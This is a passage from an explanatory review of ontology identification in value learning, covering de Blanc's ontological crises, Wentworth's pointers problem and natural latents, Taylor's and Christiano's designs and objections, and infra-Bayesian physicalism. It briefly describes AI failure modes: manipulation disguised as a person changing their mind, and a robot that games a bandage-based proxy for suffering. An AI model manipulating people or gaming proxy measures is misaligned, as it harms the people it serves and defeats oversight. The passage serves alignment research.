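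or when w is above about 0.95. Averaging works here unless the robot is nearly certain of the wrong match.

Arbital recommends asking the programmers instead, especially when different matches favour different plans. But the system then has to find the programmers in its model, which is another matching problem. It also has to know which ambiguities are worth raising. Soares imagines a system learning about human happiness that spends a week asking about wind patterns and another asking about elevation, and the programmers have lost interest by the time it asks whether the happy-looking figures need brains.

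Sometimes no fact determines which match is right. A diamond maximiser that learns about neutrons finds that some carbon atoms have two more neutrons than most. Arbital compares asking whether these atoms count as carbon to asking whether chimpanzees count as people. Even with a complete description of a chimpanzee's brain, people would still have to decide how much to care about the chimpanzee. The house robot's model might similarly have separate variables for injury, pain and fear. The specification "the dog is well" doesn't determine how to weigh them, and the owner may never have thought about it.

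### The model has no variable for what matters

Under Hibbard's rule for choosing a model, the learned model can also leave out the dog, although he doesn't discuss this. Suppose none of the robot's sensors ever responds to the dog. A program that includes the dog then predicts the history no better than one that doesn't, but it is longer. If describing the dog takes 20 extra bits, the odds against the longer program are 2²⁰ to one, or about a million to one. More data can't change these odds, because both programs assign the data the same probability.

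The agent in Hibbard's example does include the variable r in its model, because r helps to predict a display. No display shows r directly, but v takes on r's value at the next step, and the agent can see v.

Weak evidence may be enough, but it can take a long time. If including the dog improves the robot's predictions by 0.01 bits a day, perhaps because it helps predict an occasional vet's bill, the longer program will take 2,000 days to catch up, and the robot will clean fast for those five and a half years.

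The designers could require every model to include the dog, as in Kosoy's proposal, which would make U\* expressible. But if nothing the robot observes gives it evidence about the dog's health, it can never correct its initial estimate of how often fast cleaning causes injuries. If that estimate is below about 4.4%, the robot will always prefer fast cleaning.

A robot that can't sense the dog might still infer a hidden variable from the owner's behaviour. Suppose the dog spends irregular stretches at a kennel, and the owner chooses fast cleaning while it is away and careful cleaning while it is home. A variable with two long-lasting states would predict her choices well, so the robot has a reason to create one. But this variable represents whether the dog is home, and the owner cares about whether the dog is hurt. A specification of an injured dog might match nothing in this model, or match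 the wrong variable.

### The pointers problem

The owner has a world model too, and her wishes concern things in that model. In *The Pointers Problem*, Wentworth (2020) argues that this makes it hard even to say what a value learner should learn. He models a person as an expected-utility maximiser and notes that the inputs to human values are mostly *latent variables*, which people infer rather than observe. People care about trees, cars and other people, not about the light that reaches their eyes. They also care about the actual state of these things, so someone who wants a friend to be happy doesn't merely want to believe that the friend is happy.

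The pointers problem is to find which variables in the world, or in another model, correspond to the latent variables in a person's model, and to say what "correspond" means. Sometimes no variable corresponds, as in Wentworth's example of a person who values the happiness of ghosts. U\* is by definition a function of the ways the world could be, but this person's wishes don't determine such a function until someone decides what, if anything, should count in a world without ghosts.

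A helper AI that adopts the person's model therefore inherits its mistakes and may predict badly, but if the AI uses a better model, the inputs to the person's values may be undefined. Abram Demski, whose earlier posts gave the problem its name, replied to Wentworth that people have plenty of experience valuing things that turn out not to exist. He suggests that the AI learn how people would, on reflection, want it to handle such cases.

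Even when the variables exist, choices may reveal little about how people value them. Wentworth gives the example of people he will never meet. He values their happiness but never affects it, so nothing he does depends on how much he values it. Direct questions have other problems. If an AI shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks for a ranking, the person will miss a distant genocide that the pictures don't show. They will give a low rank to a world whose pictures include news reports of mass graves, so the AI may conclude that mass killings should go unreported. Asking people to rank the AI's actions instead works only if they can predict the consequences. Some actions may not fit their world model at all, just as genetic engineering would not have fitted a premodern one.

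### Do learned models contain human concepts?

All these matching problems would be easier if learned models divided the world up as people do. In *Alignment By Default*, Wentworth gives a reason to expect this. A simulation of every molecule in a forest contains the trees but has no variable for "tree". Yet neural networks trained only to predict often have a single neuron, or a simple direction in their activity, that responds to trees. He argues that this is because "tree" is a *natural abstraction*, a summary of the information about one part of the world that is relevant to distant parts. The exact position of each molecule makes no predictable difference far away, so a system with limited memory benefits from keeping only the summary.

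Wentworth personally estimates about a 70% chance that a broad class of predictive systems will end up with a simple representation of human values. He is much less confident that developers could make a system pursue those values. In his scenario, they train a second learner on imperfect data about what people want, and it uses the first system's representation of human values as a shortcut. The data must be good enough to favour human values over other concepts, but noisy enough that the learner doesn't model the flaws in how the developers collected it. He estimates a 10–20% chance that this works if the first system has the representation, or about 10% overall.

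A commenter on Arbital's article calls the problem an artifact of the diamond example. The commenter argues that diamond is so easy to define that people are tempted to write the definition directly in terms of the system's model, which nobody would do with human values. A system that had learned what "programmer" means from experience could use the same learning process to work out what the word refers to under new physics. The commenter still sees a problem in getting agents to care about the world, but thinks ontology identification is a strange way to approach it.

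In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024), Wentworth traces most of his disagreement with Yudkowsky to natural abstractions. He thinks Yudkowsky expects advanced AIs to use concepts so alien that no short translation from human concepts exists, and he gives this view a 10–20% chance of being basically right. In what appears to be his own reply, Yudkowsky writes that he would not be surprised to find a concept of electrons in an AI, but that he expects larger differences in concepts that depend on the thinker's own workings, such as "easy to understand". He puts human values in this group. He also doubts that current training methods can reliably aim a system at a concept it already has.

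Another commenter on the essay responds that anything that predicts people well will need to represent their values, because treating people as pursuing goals is an efficient way to predict them. A teacher who knows the right answer to a problem can more easily predict students' mistakes. Similarly, an AI could better predict people's muddled statements about their values if it knew what they were trying to express. This argument applies to an AI that reads a great deal of what people write, but not to a robot that senses only a floor. The commenter also sees little reason to expect the AI's own goals to resemble the human values it represents. Soares makes a similar point by noting that people understand that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction, and use contraceptives anyway.

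Recent work suggests that developers may find it hard to confirm a match. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) argues that exams designed for people are valid tests of a language model only if the model misunderstands concepts in the ways people do. Otherwise, it can give the right answers without having the concept. *A Test Suite for Concepts* (2026) finds large gaps in the research on natural abstractions, including too few concrete examples and a loose connection between those examples and the mathematics.

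Suppose the house robot's developers find a variable that is high for all 200 of their photographs of injured dogs and low for 200 photographs of healthy ones. The variable might be responding to bandages, even though a person who sorted the photographs that well would almost certainly know what an injured dog looks like. A robot that used this variable to measure the dog's suffering could lower the measurement by removing the bandages. *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations* (2021) warns that an approximation to human values is almost never good enough for a system to optimise.

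## What happens to the candidate objectives when the ontology is replaced?

An agent that keeps learning will sometimes replace its world model, and its utility function may then refer to things that the new model doesn't contain. This is called an ontological crisis, a term from de Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011). In his example, which is similar to the diamond maximiser, an agent has to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. Temperature depends on how atoms move, but the agent then adopts a quantum model that may not include atoms. *Embedded Agency* (2019) mentions ontological crises as a case where models at different levels don't match.

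An agent whose utility depends only on its observations avoids the crisis, but de Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because the people who build an agent care about what it does to the world. He proposes automatically translating the utility function from the old model to the new one.

### How de Blanc's translation works

De Blanc considers models with a finite number of hidden states. When the agent takes an action x, the model moves to a new state, and a matrix Tˣ gives the probability of each new state given the previous one. The agent then receives an observation, and a matrix A gives the probability of each observation in the new state. The old and new models have the same actions and possible observations.

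The translation uses a map φ′ that takes each state of the new model to a probability distribution over states of the old one. The utility of a new state s is then the average utility of the old states it might correspond to:

U₁(s) = Σ φ′(o | s) × U₀(o), summed over the old states o.

This φ′ links two ontologies, whereas the coarse-graining map φ links the world to one ontology. An agent that has both models can compute φ′, but it would need a complete description of the world to compute φ.

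De Blanc wants φ′ to depend only on the structure of the two models, whatever labels their states have. If the models are identical apart from the labels, φ′ should match the states one to one, and if they are nearly identical it should nearly do so. He therefore adds a second map, ψ, from old states to new ones, and looks for the pair that best lets each model simulate the other. To simulate an action in the new model, the agent translates its state into the old model with φ′, applies the old transition matrix and translates the result back with ψ. The agent chooses φ′ and ψ to minimise

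Σₓ [ D(T₁ˣ ‖ ψT₀ˣφ′) + D(T₀ˣ ‖ φ′T₁ˣψ) ] + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ′) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁ψ).

Each column of these matrices is a probability distribution, and D adds up the Kullback–Leibler divergences between corresponding columns. The last two terms follow de Blanc's prose description. His printed formula has ψA₀φ′ and φ′A₁ψ in their place, but the dimensions of those matrices don't fit together.

### A corridor with an extra square

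De Blanc tested the method on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares. It can move left or right, and stays where it is if it walks into a wall. It sees whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it discovers that the corridor has five squares.

He searched for φ′ and ψ by hill-climbing, which starts from random values and keeps making small improvements. The runs stopped at several local optima, and he reported the best result of ten runs. The table shows his map and its effect on three goals. Only the first goal is his, but the effects on the other two follow from the same map.

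| New square | Old square it maps to | Goal: old square 4 | Goal: old square 2 | Goal: old square 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 (probability 0.503) or 3 (0.496) | 0 | 0.503 | 0.496 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The goal of standing at the right end is unchanged, which matches de Blanc's intuition. A goal of standing on an inner square becomes a goal over two squares, with a utility of 1 on one and about 0.5 on the other.

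The translation changes what the agent does. The agent can stand still only at the ends, so if it wants to be on old square 2, it has to keep stepping off and back. In the four-square model, it averages 0.5 per step whether it steps left or right. After the translation, alternating between new squares 2 and 3 averages about 0.75, while alternating between 2 and 1 still averages 0.5. The agent now has a reason to prefer the right side, which its original goal did not give it.

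The simulation is also least accurate in the middle. Moving right from new square 3 takes the agent to new square 4. The translation treats new square 3 as old square 2 or 3 with about equal probability, so moving right leads to old square 3 (with probability 0.503) or old square 4. The map ψ then sends old square 4 to new square 5, and old square 3 to new square 4 with probability 0.715 and new square 3 with probability 0.283. The simulation therefore assigns a probability of only 0.503 × 0.715 = 0.36 to new square 4, the correct result, and about 0.50 to new square 5.

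De Blanc observes that translating a state to the other model and back nearly recovers it. That holds at the ends, but new square 3 comes back as itself with probability only 0.276, which is lower than its probability of coming back as either neighbour. In one of the two matrices he prints for these round trips, a column of probabilities sums to 1.136 because its top entry is wrongly given as 0.137, when his maps give 0.001.

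He calls the method ad hoc and says it is intractable for large ontologies. He leaves open how to handle continuous models, time steps of different lengths and changes to the agent's sensors or motors. *What's a good ontology?* (2015) also treats the paper as a preliminary attempt, and raises the open question of when changing the number of variables in a model leaves its answers the same.

A better search also would not help when the old ontology gives two different goals the same utility function. In the four-square model, "the right end" and "three steps from the left end" are the same square, so wanting either gives the same utility function. In the five-square model, they are squares 5 and 4. De Blanc mentions that square 4 is a possible, if less plausible, answer, but his map depends only on the structure of the models, so it sends both goals to square 5. A value learner could keep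 both readings open only if it had a separate candidate for each, and the old ontology could not express them separately.

### What translation does to a prior

Translating a prior is straightforward once φ′ is available. Each candidate objective keeps its probability, and the translated utility function replaces the original. Suppose the house robot began with an ontology of clean and dirty floors, has watched its owner choose careful cleaning fifty times, and is 99.8% sure of "clean is good". It then learns a better model with four states, which record whether the floor is clean or dirty and whether the dog is well or hurt.

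The natural φ′ sends both "clean, dog well" and "clean, dog hurt" to "clean", because the floor looks and behaves the same in both. Every translated candidate therefore values these two states equally:

| New state | Maps to | "Clean is good" | "Dirty is good" | U\* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, dog well | Clean | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Clean, dog hurt | Clean | 1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Dirty, dog well | Dirty | 0 | 1 | 0.6 |
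| Dirty, dog hurt | Dirty | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The robot now correctly predicts that fast cleaning will hurt the dog nine times out of ten, but it still scores fast cleaning 1 and careful cleaning 0.9. The posterior doesn't change either, because the candidates imply the same predictions about the owner as before. De Blanc would not count this as a failure of translation, since every candidate means what it meant before. The new ontology can express U\*, but the prior gives it zero probability until someone adds it as a candidate and chooses a probability for it.

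A map that splits a new state between several old ones can give that state a value that none of the old states had, like the 0.5 in the corridor. In principle, such a map could even produce U\*. The translated version of "clean is good" would be identical to U\* if φ′ sent "clean, dog hurt" to "clean" with probability 0.1 and "dirty, dog well" to "clean" with probability 0.6. But this map would be very bad at predicting what the floor looks like, which is what de Blanc's criterion checks. The added distinctions would also come from a map that was built without any information about the owner's wishes.

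A utility function on n₀ old states consists of n₀ numbers, and translation is linear, so the translated functions form a space of at most n₀ dimensions. If the new model has more than n₀ states, it has some utility functions that no prior over the old ones can produce. In the corridor, for example, the value of new square 3 is always about halfway between the values of its neighbours, so no goal in the four-square model translates into the goal of standing on the middle square.

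De Blanc's method also translates a goal when it might be better not to. In the philosophy thesis *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, Pärnpuu (2016) considers an agent that has to locate someone's sister and then learns that there is no sister. The map φ′ must assign each state of the new model to old states, and the sister has a location in every old state. The translated goal is therefore well defined, and the agent keeps pursuing whatever in its new model behaves most like finding her.

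Pärnpuu argues that ontology identification is several problems that need different tools. Some changes make a model more or less detailed, as when subatomic physics replaces atomic theory. Others change the context, as when a pointed finger is harmless in one culture but an insult in another. The house robot's discovery of the dog is a change in detail. De Blanc's method is best suited to this kind of change, but U\* is still excluded afterwards.

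People in Pärnpuu's examples decide which of their old goals to keep, as well as translating them into the new ontology. A devout Christian who loses her faith, for example, may go on helping the poor because she finds she still wants to, and justify it in a new way. De Blanc likewise suggests studying how people reinterpret their values, since an agent meant to serve human values may need to know how they do it.

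### When an old concept is sure to have a counterpart

De Blanc searches for the best available map, with no guarantee that it will be good. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) proves conditions under which a concept in one model must be a function of the concepts in another.

Wentworth and Lorell consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observable quantities, X₁ and X₂. Each agent explains how the observables are related with its own latent variable, and the observables are independent once that variable is known. Wentworth and Lorell prove that Alice's variable is guaranteed to be a function of Bob's, whatever variable Bob uses, exactly when X₁ alone and X₂ alone are each enough to determine Alice's variable. They call such a variable a *natural latent*. One of their examples is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. We can determine the temperature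 from any sizeable part of the gas, and distant parts are independent once we know it.

The condition is sufficient because Bob's variable explains everything X₁ and X₂ have in common, so it must determine anything that each of them determines. The condition is necessary because Bob could use X₁ as his latent variable, since X₁ and X₂ are trivially independent given X₁. Alice's variable is therefore guaranteed to be a function of Bob's only if it is a function of X₁. The same argument applies to X₂. The theorem has an approximate version, in which each observable leaves only a little uncertainty about Alice's variable.

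Suppose the house robot has its microphone again. After a fast clean, a single listen doesn't help it guess whether the dog is hurt, because "hurt" is the better guess even after silence. But if it listens ten times in the morning and ten times in the evening, the dog's condition stays the same all day, and the sounds are otherwise independent, the robot can tell from either set of ten whether the dog is hurt with about 99.8% accuracy. The dog's condition is therefore close to a natural latent over the two sets of recordings, so any other model that explains how the recordings are related must also very nearly determine whether the dog is hurt.

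This is good news for an owner whose robot keeps improving its model, as long as the robot already represents the dog. The theorem's guarantee applies only to distinctions the old ontology made, so if that ontology contained only the floor, the guarantee would not cover the dog.

The theorem also requires the two models to agree about the observables, but agents often change models because the new one predicts better. In the corridor example, the four-square model predicts that the agent will see the right end after three steps from the left end, and the five-square model predicts that it won't. When the models disagree like this, the guarantee can apply only to observables on which the old model was already right.

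### Learning goals in someone else's ontology

De Blanc starts from a utility function that programmers wrote in an ontology they understood. A value learner has to infer a utility function from people, who have ontologies of their own. Jessica Taylor, who worked on the problem at MIRI, compared two designs for such a learner. In both, the AI observes what a person sees and does.

In the first design, the AI has a joint prior over the person's ontology and a utility function on that ontology, along with a model of how people choose. After learning all of this from behaviour, it translates the utility function into its own ontology with a map like de Blanc's. In the second design, the AI has a prior over utility functions defined on its own ontology, so it needs no translation. Taylor noted that the existing methods for inferring rewards from behaviour worked this way, because they didn't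 distinguish the person's ontology from the AI's.

Taylor rejected the second design because it assumes that people plan with the AI's model of the world. For her, an ontology includes both a list of states and a model of how they change. Suppose the house robot represents the dog and correctly predicts that fast cleaning hurts the dog 90% of the time, while the robot's owner thinks the figure is 2%. The owner has the utility function U\*, so she thinks fast cleaning is worth 0.982 and careful cleaning 0.96. She asks for fast cleaning two days in a row.

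If the robot assumes that she shares its beliefs, fast cleaning is worth only 0.19 to her under U\*. With β = 5, each of her requests then has a probability of 0.018 under U\* and 0.62 under "clean is good". U\* was in the prior and the robot's model of the house is correct, but after two requests the odds are about 1,190 to 1 against U\*, because the robot interprets her mistake about the world as indifference to the dog.

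Under the first design, the robot can consider the hypothesis that she has U\* and believes the injury rate is 2%. Each request has a probability of 0.49 under that hypothesis, so two requests favour "clean is good" by only about 1.6 to 1.

Someone could try to save the second design with a more elaborate model of human error. Taylor replied that to explain the mistakes people make because their ontology is wrong, the error model would have to describe that ontology and how their goals relate to the AI's terms. The second design would then be as complex as the first. *The AI is the model* supports her on this point, arguing that what a person wants, such as going to the gym, is not a specific state of the model an AI uses to predict the world.

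In the first design, the prior now needs to include the person's ontology as well as the utility function. If every human ontology the robot considers contains only floors, the prior excludes U\* again, no matter how much the robot itself knows about dogs.

### Why the mapping has to be so reliable

An AI that has learned a person's ontology and utility function doesn't have to translate them. Taylor listed three ways it could plan: imitate what the person would do, search for the plan that looks best according to the person's own model, or translate the utility function into its own ontology and use its own predictions.

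A robot that plans with the mistaken owner's model cleans fast, whereas one that combines her utility function with its own estimate of the injury rate cleans carefully. Only the third way makes full use of what the AI knows, so Taylor concentrated on it.

She concluded that the mapping would have to be very powerful and reliable, which made her pessimistic about the design. Her main example is autonomy. Suppose a person's ontology records how much control they have over their own life. A history in which the AI manipulates them should then map to one in which they have little control. But the AI's ontology might describe the manipulation only as a long series of conversations, after which the person agrees with the AI. If the mapping translates this as "the person changed their mind", the manipulation looks harmless.

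Planning makes such errors more harmful, because the AI looks for the plan that scores highest after translation. Suppose the mapping is right about almost everything but wrongly gives a utility of 1 to one plan in a million. A house robot that compares three plans will almost certainly not encounter one of these wrongly scored plans. If a more capable robot compares ten million plans, and the best of the correctly translated ones is worth 0.96, it will find about ten wrongly scored plans and carry out one of them.

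Uncertainty about the mapping also becomes uncertainty about the utility function, and Taylor pointed out that averaging over candidates then depends on how "loud" each one is, meaning how large its numbers are. Translation can change the loudness. Suppose the agent in de Blanc's corridor switches in the opposite direction, from five squares to four, and gives equal probability to a goal on the right end and a goal on the middle square. Before the change, each of those two squares is worth 0.5 on average. After ψ translates the goals, the middle-square goal is worth at most 0.283 anywhere in the corridor. Its best square then contributes only 0.14 to the average, while the right end still contributes 0.5, although the agent has learned nothing about which goal is correct.

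Taylor thought that some version of minimax, which chooses the plan with the best worst case, might be a cautious alternative to averaging. A commenter suggested treating the candidates as parties to a negotiation and using the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of their gains over a fallback outcome. Rescaling all of one candidate's utilities doesn't change which plan wins, so a candidate can't gain influence through the scale of its utilities, but the method doesn't restore distinctions that the mapping has blurred.

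### Christiano's objection

In the comments, Paul Christiano questioned whether ontology identification was the right problem to work on. He was more concerned with what he calls the *easy goal inference problem*, working out what a person wants from complete information about what they would do in any situation. It is easy only in that data and computing power are unlimited. People make mistakes, so the AI must still separate their values from their errors. Christiano saw no credible strategy for this. He expected that any real solution would deal with ontologies along the way, and that a separate solution for ontologies would contribute little to it.

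The example of the mistaken owner supports his view. She and the robot share an ontology of floors and dogs, and the robot misjudges her because it fails to model her false belief. A method that could recognise false beliefs in general might also recognise those that come from an outdated ontology.

Taylor said she mostly agreed with this intuition. She had kept working on ontologies partly because simple versions of the problem matter outside value learning, such as in an AI that carries out concrete physical tasks, and partly because she saw few promising ways to attack goal inference directly. Christiano answered that there would still be few, whatever anyone learned about ontologies. He suspected the goal inference problem was ill-posed and thought researchers should avoid approaches that depend on solving it. The approaches he knew of that avoid it define everything in terms of human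 behaviour, so they avoid ontology identification too.

Christiano acknowledged that imitating people, or choosing the plan that looks best in their model, works well only if people can develop a model of the world as good as the AI's. If they can't, the AI will share mistakes like the owner's 2%. Christiano was still much more optimistic about enabling people to develop such a model than about translating their utility functions.

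Christiano also doubted that translation could capture human concepts at all. A map like φ′ takes each detailed state to a coarser one, which treats everything people know as a summary of the physical facts. He thought much human knowledge doesn't have this form at any level of detail, except in the weak sense in which facts about his dog are facts about physics. Taylor agreed that coarse-graining would not be enough. She wanted a model with several levels in which the higher-level facts need not be functions of the lower-level ones, and which could keep the concept of diamond while learning new physics. She thought it plausible that a few researchers could build something useful of this kind in a few years.

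### When no reward works in both models

Both of Taylor's designs assume there is a utility function to find. Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024) argue in *Expectation Alignment* that when a person and a robot have different models of a task, there may be no reward function that suits both.

Mechergui and Sreedharan start from a person's expectations, which are limits on how often the robot should visit certain states, such as "never enter this room" or "reach the kitchen at some point". A reward is *human-sufficient* if every policy the person thinks the robot might choose would meet the expectations in the person's model. It is *misspecified* if some policy that is optimal in the robot's model fails to meet the expectations in that model. They prove that in some tasks every human-sufficient reward is misspecified.

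In their example, a robot can press one of two switches. One leads to a safe end state and the other to an unsafe one, but the person has confused them. To get the behaviour she expects, she has to reward pressing the switch she thinks is safe, which leads the real robot to the unsafe state. Any reward that made the robot press the right switch would look wrong to her. The robot can reach the safe state, and she wants it to, but no reward makes it do so in both her model and the real one.

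The example depends on Mechergui and Sreedharan's choice to define rewards on pairs of states and actions. The robot can't act in an end state, so the only things to reward are the two switch presses. If the reward could depend on the end state, a reward of 1 for safe and 0 for unsafe would work in both models, and the confusion about the switches would do no harm. The example therefore shows that objectives defined on actions may not survive a change of model, but it is weaker evidence against objectives defined on outcomes. Mechergui and Sreedharan observe that the expectations carry over between the models even when the reward does not.

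They use this in an algorithm that reconstructs the expectations from the reward. It assumes that the robot knows the person's model and that she chose her reward by working out the optimal policies in that model. Any state that none of those policies visits might be one she wants the robot to avoid, and any state that they all visit might be a goal. The robot looks for a policy in its own model that avoids every state of the first kind and reaches every state of the second. If it can't find one, it asks her about the states that prevent this.

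Mechergui and Sreedharan tested this in five types of grid world, from 3 × 3 to 12 × 12 squares, in which the person was wrong about things like obstacles, doors or puddles. The robot needed between 1.4 and 14.25 questions on average, far fewer than the number of squares. A simplified version of *inverse reward design*, which treats the stated reward as evidence about a true one, asked no questions and violated between 0.9 and 6 expectations on average. The algorithm violates none by design if the answers are correct. In these tests, the answers came directly from the true list of goals and forbidden squares.

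In most of the paper, the two models have the same states. Mechergui and Sreedharan add that their approach also works if the robot's model is more detailed, as long as some map from the robot's states to the person's covers all of the person's states. The original house robot fails this condition. It has two states and its owner has four, so any map from its states to hers misses at least two. It could ask her whether to avoid a dirty floor, but it could not ask about the dog.

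## Is there an outcome space broad enough to leave nothing out?

To avoid omissions, a designer could define the candidate objectives on Ω, the full set of ways the world could be, so that U\* is expressible by definition. But a system needs a format for writing down the members of Ω, and any format is another ontology. A list of classical atoms and their positions, for example, cannot describe a universe that obeys quantum mechanics. Instrumental reward functions avoid this problem only for differences that the agent's own actions and observations can reveal.

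Other proposals define objectives on propositions, on the computations that the universe runs, or on variables that any accurate model must determine.

### Desirability without complete worlds

*An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (Demski, 2020) defines *reductive utility* as the view that rational preferences are a computable function of complete physical worlds. On this view, if the universe consists of quarks and people care about beauty, the utility function must contain a beauty detector that works on quarks. Someone who knew every physical fact about a world would also know how good it was.

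Demski prefers to start from whatever an agent can think about, whether tables or quarks. He uses Jeffrey-Bolker decision theory, which assigns a number called *desirability* to each proposition, such as "the floor is clean" or "the robot cleans fast". The theory does not need complete worlds, and its usual axioms rule them out by assuming that every proposition can be split into more specific ones.

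The central axiom concerns averaging. London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, state it for two propositions A and B that cannot both be true. If A is better than B, then "A or B" ranks strictly between them, and if they are equally good, "A or B" is exactly as good as each. Together with axioms about ordering, continuity and equal probability, this implies that the agent's preferences fit some probability function P and desirability function U with

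U(A or B) = [ P(A) × U(A) + P(B) × U(B) ] / [ P(A) + P(B) ].

If the dog is well in 95% of the cases where the floor is clean, the desirability of "the floor is clean" is 0.955. This is the same average that made the robot clean fast when its designers used it as a fixed score. In Jeffrey-Bolker theory, plans are propositions too, so "the robot cleans fast" has its own desirability, 0.19, which the robot can compare directly with 0.96 for careful cleaning. But the 0.19 still mixes values with beliefs, as a score for an interaction history does.

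The theory also leaves room for distinctions that the robot has yet to draw. Suppose the robot knows only about floors and gives "the floor is clean" a desirability of 1. It then learns about the dog and splits this proposition in two. If a is the desirability of a clean floor with a healthy dog and b that of a clean floor with a hurt dog, the averaging rule requires

0.95a + 0.05b = 1.

A robot that doesn't care about the dog satisfies this with a = b = 1. A robot that cares a great deal about the dog satisfies it with a = 1.05 and b = 0.05. Jeffrey-Bolker theory allows both robots and gives no reason to prefer either.

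In a review of *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, Kosoy agrees that the ontology problem is real but thinks the theory only hints at a solution. A complete solution would have to specify the language in which the agent builds its propositions, explain how observations change the desirability of those propositions, and prove that the resulting agent behaves well. An agent whose language has no word for the dog can't form a proposition about it to evaluate.

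In this theory, a value learner might also be unable to separate someone's beliefs from their values, even with complete knowledge of their preferences. Suppose one owner thinks her dog is equally likely to be well, frightened or hurt, and values these at 1, 0.5 and 0. A second owner gives them probabilities of 6/15, 5/15 and 4/15, and values them at 1, 0.6 and 0. The two rank every proposition about the dog in the same order. For example, each is indifferent between "the dog is frightened" and "the dog is either well or hurt", which the first owner values at 0.5 and the second at 0.6. London and Mohseni note that further assumptions, such as utilities without limits or direct judgments about which propositions are more probable, remove this ambiguity.

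### Goals that no program can check

Demski's other argument concerns goals such as "never hurt the dog", which Wyeth and Hutter's continuity condition rules out. Such goals are not computable either, because no finite stretch of good behaviour shows that they have been met. In Demski's example, an agent may push a button on any day. Pushing it at some point is worth 10, and never pushing it is worth −10. A program that searches a complete world for the push will run forever if there isn't one.

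In Jeffrey-Bolker theory, the agent needs only a probability p that it will ever push the button, and its expected utility is 20p − 10. Suppose it starts with p = 0.9 and assigns probability 0.9 × 2⁻ᵗ to pushing on day t. Its expected utility is 8 at first, about 0.6 after three days without a push, and about −9.8 after ten. Each update is easy to compute, even though the utility of a complete world is not.

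Kosoy doubts that this works in general. Suppose a program chosen at random runs in the background, and the agent pushes the button when the program halts. The probability of each finite sequence of days is computable, but the probability that the agent ever pushes the button is not, because computing it would require solving the halting problem. She also questions whether anyone needs such goals, given how little researchers understand even the computable ones.

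Demski favours a version based on *logical induction*, a theory of how an agent with limited computing power can improve its beliefs about mathematics. The agent has no utility function, only estimates that it keeps revising in ways a clever bettor could not easily exploit. He admits that such an agent might put off pushing the button forever while still believing it would push it one day.

### Values about which computations are running

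*Infra-Bayesian physicalism* (Kosoy and Appel, 2021) keeps a function for the agent to optimise but changes its domain. The agent can consider hypotheses with completely different physical states, such as atoms in one and quantum fields in another, so no single function of physical states would make sense in all of them. But every hypothesis refers to the same set of computer programs, so the paper defines the agent's loss (negative utility) on facts about which programs the universe is running and what they output.

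The agent needs a test for whether a universe is running a program. Roughly, a program is running if a different output would have made the physical world different. Suppose a program outputs 0 or 1 and the agent doesn't know which. According to one hypothesis, a lamp is lit with probability 0.9 if the output is 0 and 0.2 if it is 1. The gap of 0.7 means the probability that the universe is not running the program is at most 0.3. If the lamp behaved the same way for both outputs, it would give no evidence that the program was running. Kosoy and Appel call the general form of this calculation the *bridge transform*.

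The calculation requires *infra-Bayesian* hypotheses. Each one is a set of probability distributions, and the agent judges each plan by the distribution in the set under which that plan does worst. With ordinary Bayesian hypotheses, which are single distributions, the test would count nearly every program as running.

Kosoy and Appel illustrate the idea with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to fixed rules. An agent could value gliders, small patterns that travel across the grid. The relevant programs are those that compute each cell's next state, and a glider is real if the universe is running the computations that produce it. For an agent that values diamond, the designers choose a theory of physics in which diamond has a definition, and the relevant programs simulate that theory. The agent can then replace its own theory of physics without losing the goal.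 Kosoy and Appel suggest that human preferences might have the same form, with a "theory of people" in place of the theory of physics. They have not worked out how to handle theories that involve chance.

They considered a simpler design in which every hypothesis comes with a map from its physical states to a fixed ontology of values, like the coarse model of floors and dogs in Kosoy's other proposal. One of their objections is that such maps distort a prior that favours simple hypotheses. Once a hypothesis contains a map that can identify paperclips, adding an absurd law takes little extra code. For example, the law could say that a constant of physics doubles if all the paperclips are red. The agent would assign such laws far too much probability.

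The computational domain makes some ordinary values hard to state. The bridge transform can establish that a program is running but never that it isn't, since a closer look at the universe might reveal the program in some small-scale process. So the loss can never go up when more programs run, a constraint Kosoy and Appel call the *monotonicity principle*. If the designers supply a loss function that violates it, the agent behaves as if they had supplied one that obeys it.

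Suppose the owner's old dog is in constant, untreatable pain, and she would rather have it put to sleep. A suffering dog involves more dog-related computation than no dog, so under the principle no loss function can rank a painless death above continued suffering for the dog's own sake. More generally, no outcome can be worse than the destruction of everything that matters. In Kosoy and Appel's constructions, the loss also depends only on the best copy of the important part of the world, so an agent that created several disconnected worlds would not mind if all but one were terrible.

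They acknowledge that people seem to have preferences that violate the principle. They think the most plausible explanation is that the principle holds for agents that regard themselves as purely physical, and people don't regard themselves that way. They also suspect that the practical damage would be small, because an agent would rarely have to choose between destroying everything and something even worse, but they say this needs more careful analysis.

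The domain also excludes values that depend on what carries out a computation. A fully detailed computer simulation of a healthy dog would apparently count as much as a living dog, and many dog owners would disagree.

### Variables that any accurate model must determine

Natural latents may offer a narrower domain that would remain usable when the ontology changes. A natural latent is a variable that meets two conditions, which Wentworth and Lorell call *mediation* (two observables are independent once we know the variable) and *redundancy* (each observable alone determines it). If a house robot's objectives depended only on natural latents, the robot could recover those latents from any other model that makes the same predictions about the observables and explains the link between them.

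Wentworth and Lorell also show that two natural latents over the same observables must determine each other. If an owner and a robot each found one, they would therefore have the same variable, though they might label its values differently.

Natural latents don't always exist. Suppose two cameras print the day of the week on their pictures, and pictures taken on the same day are otherwise unrelated. The day of the week is then a natural latent over the pictures. If both cameras also recorded the weather, the day alone would no longer explain everything the pictures had in common.

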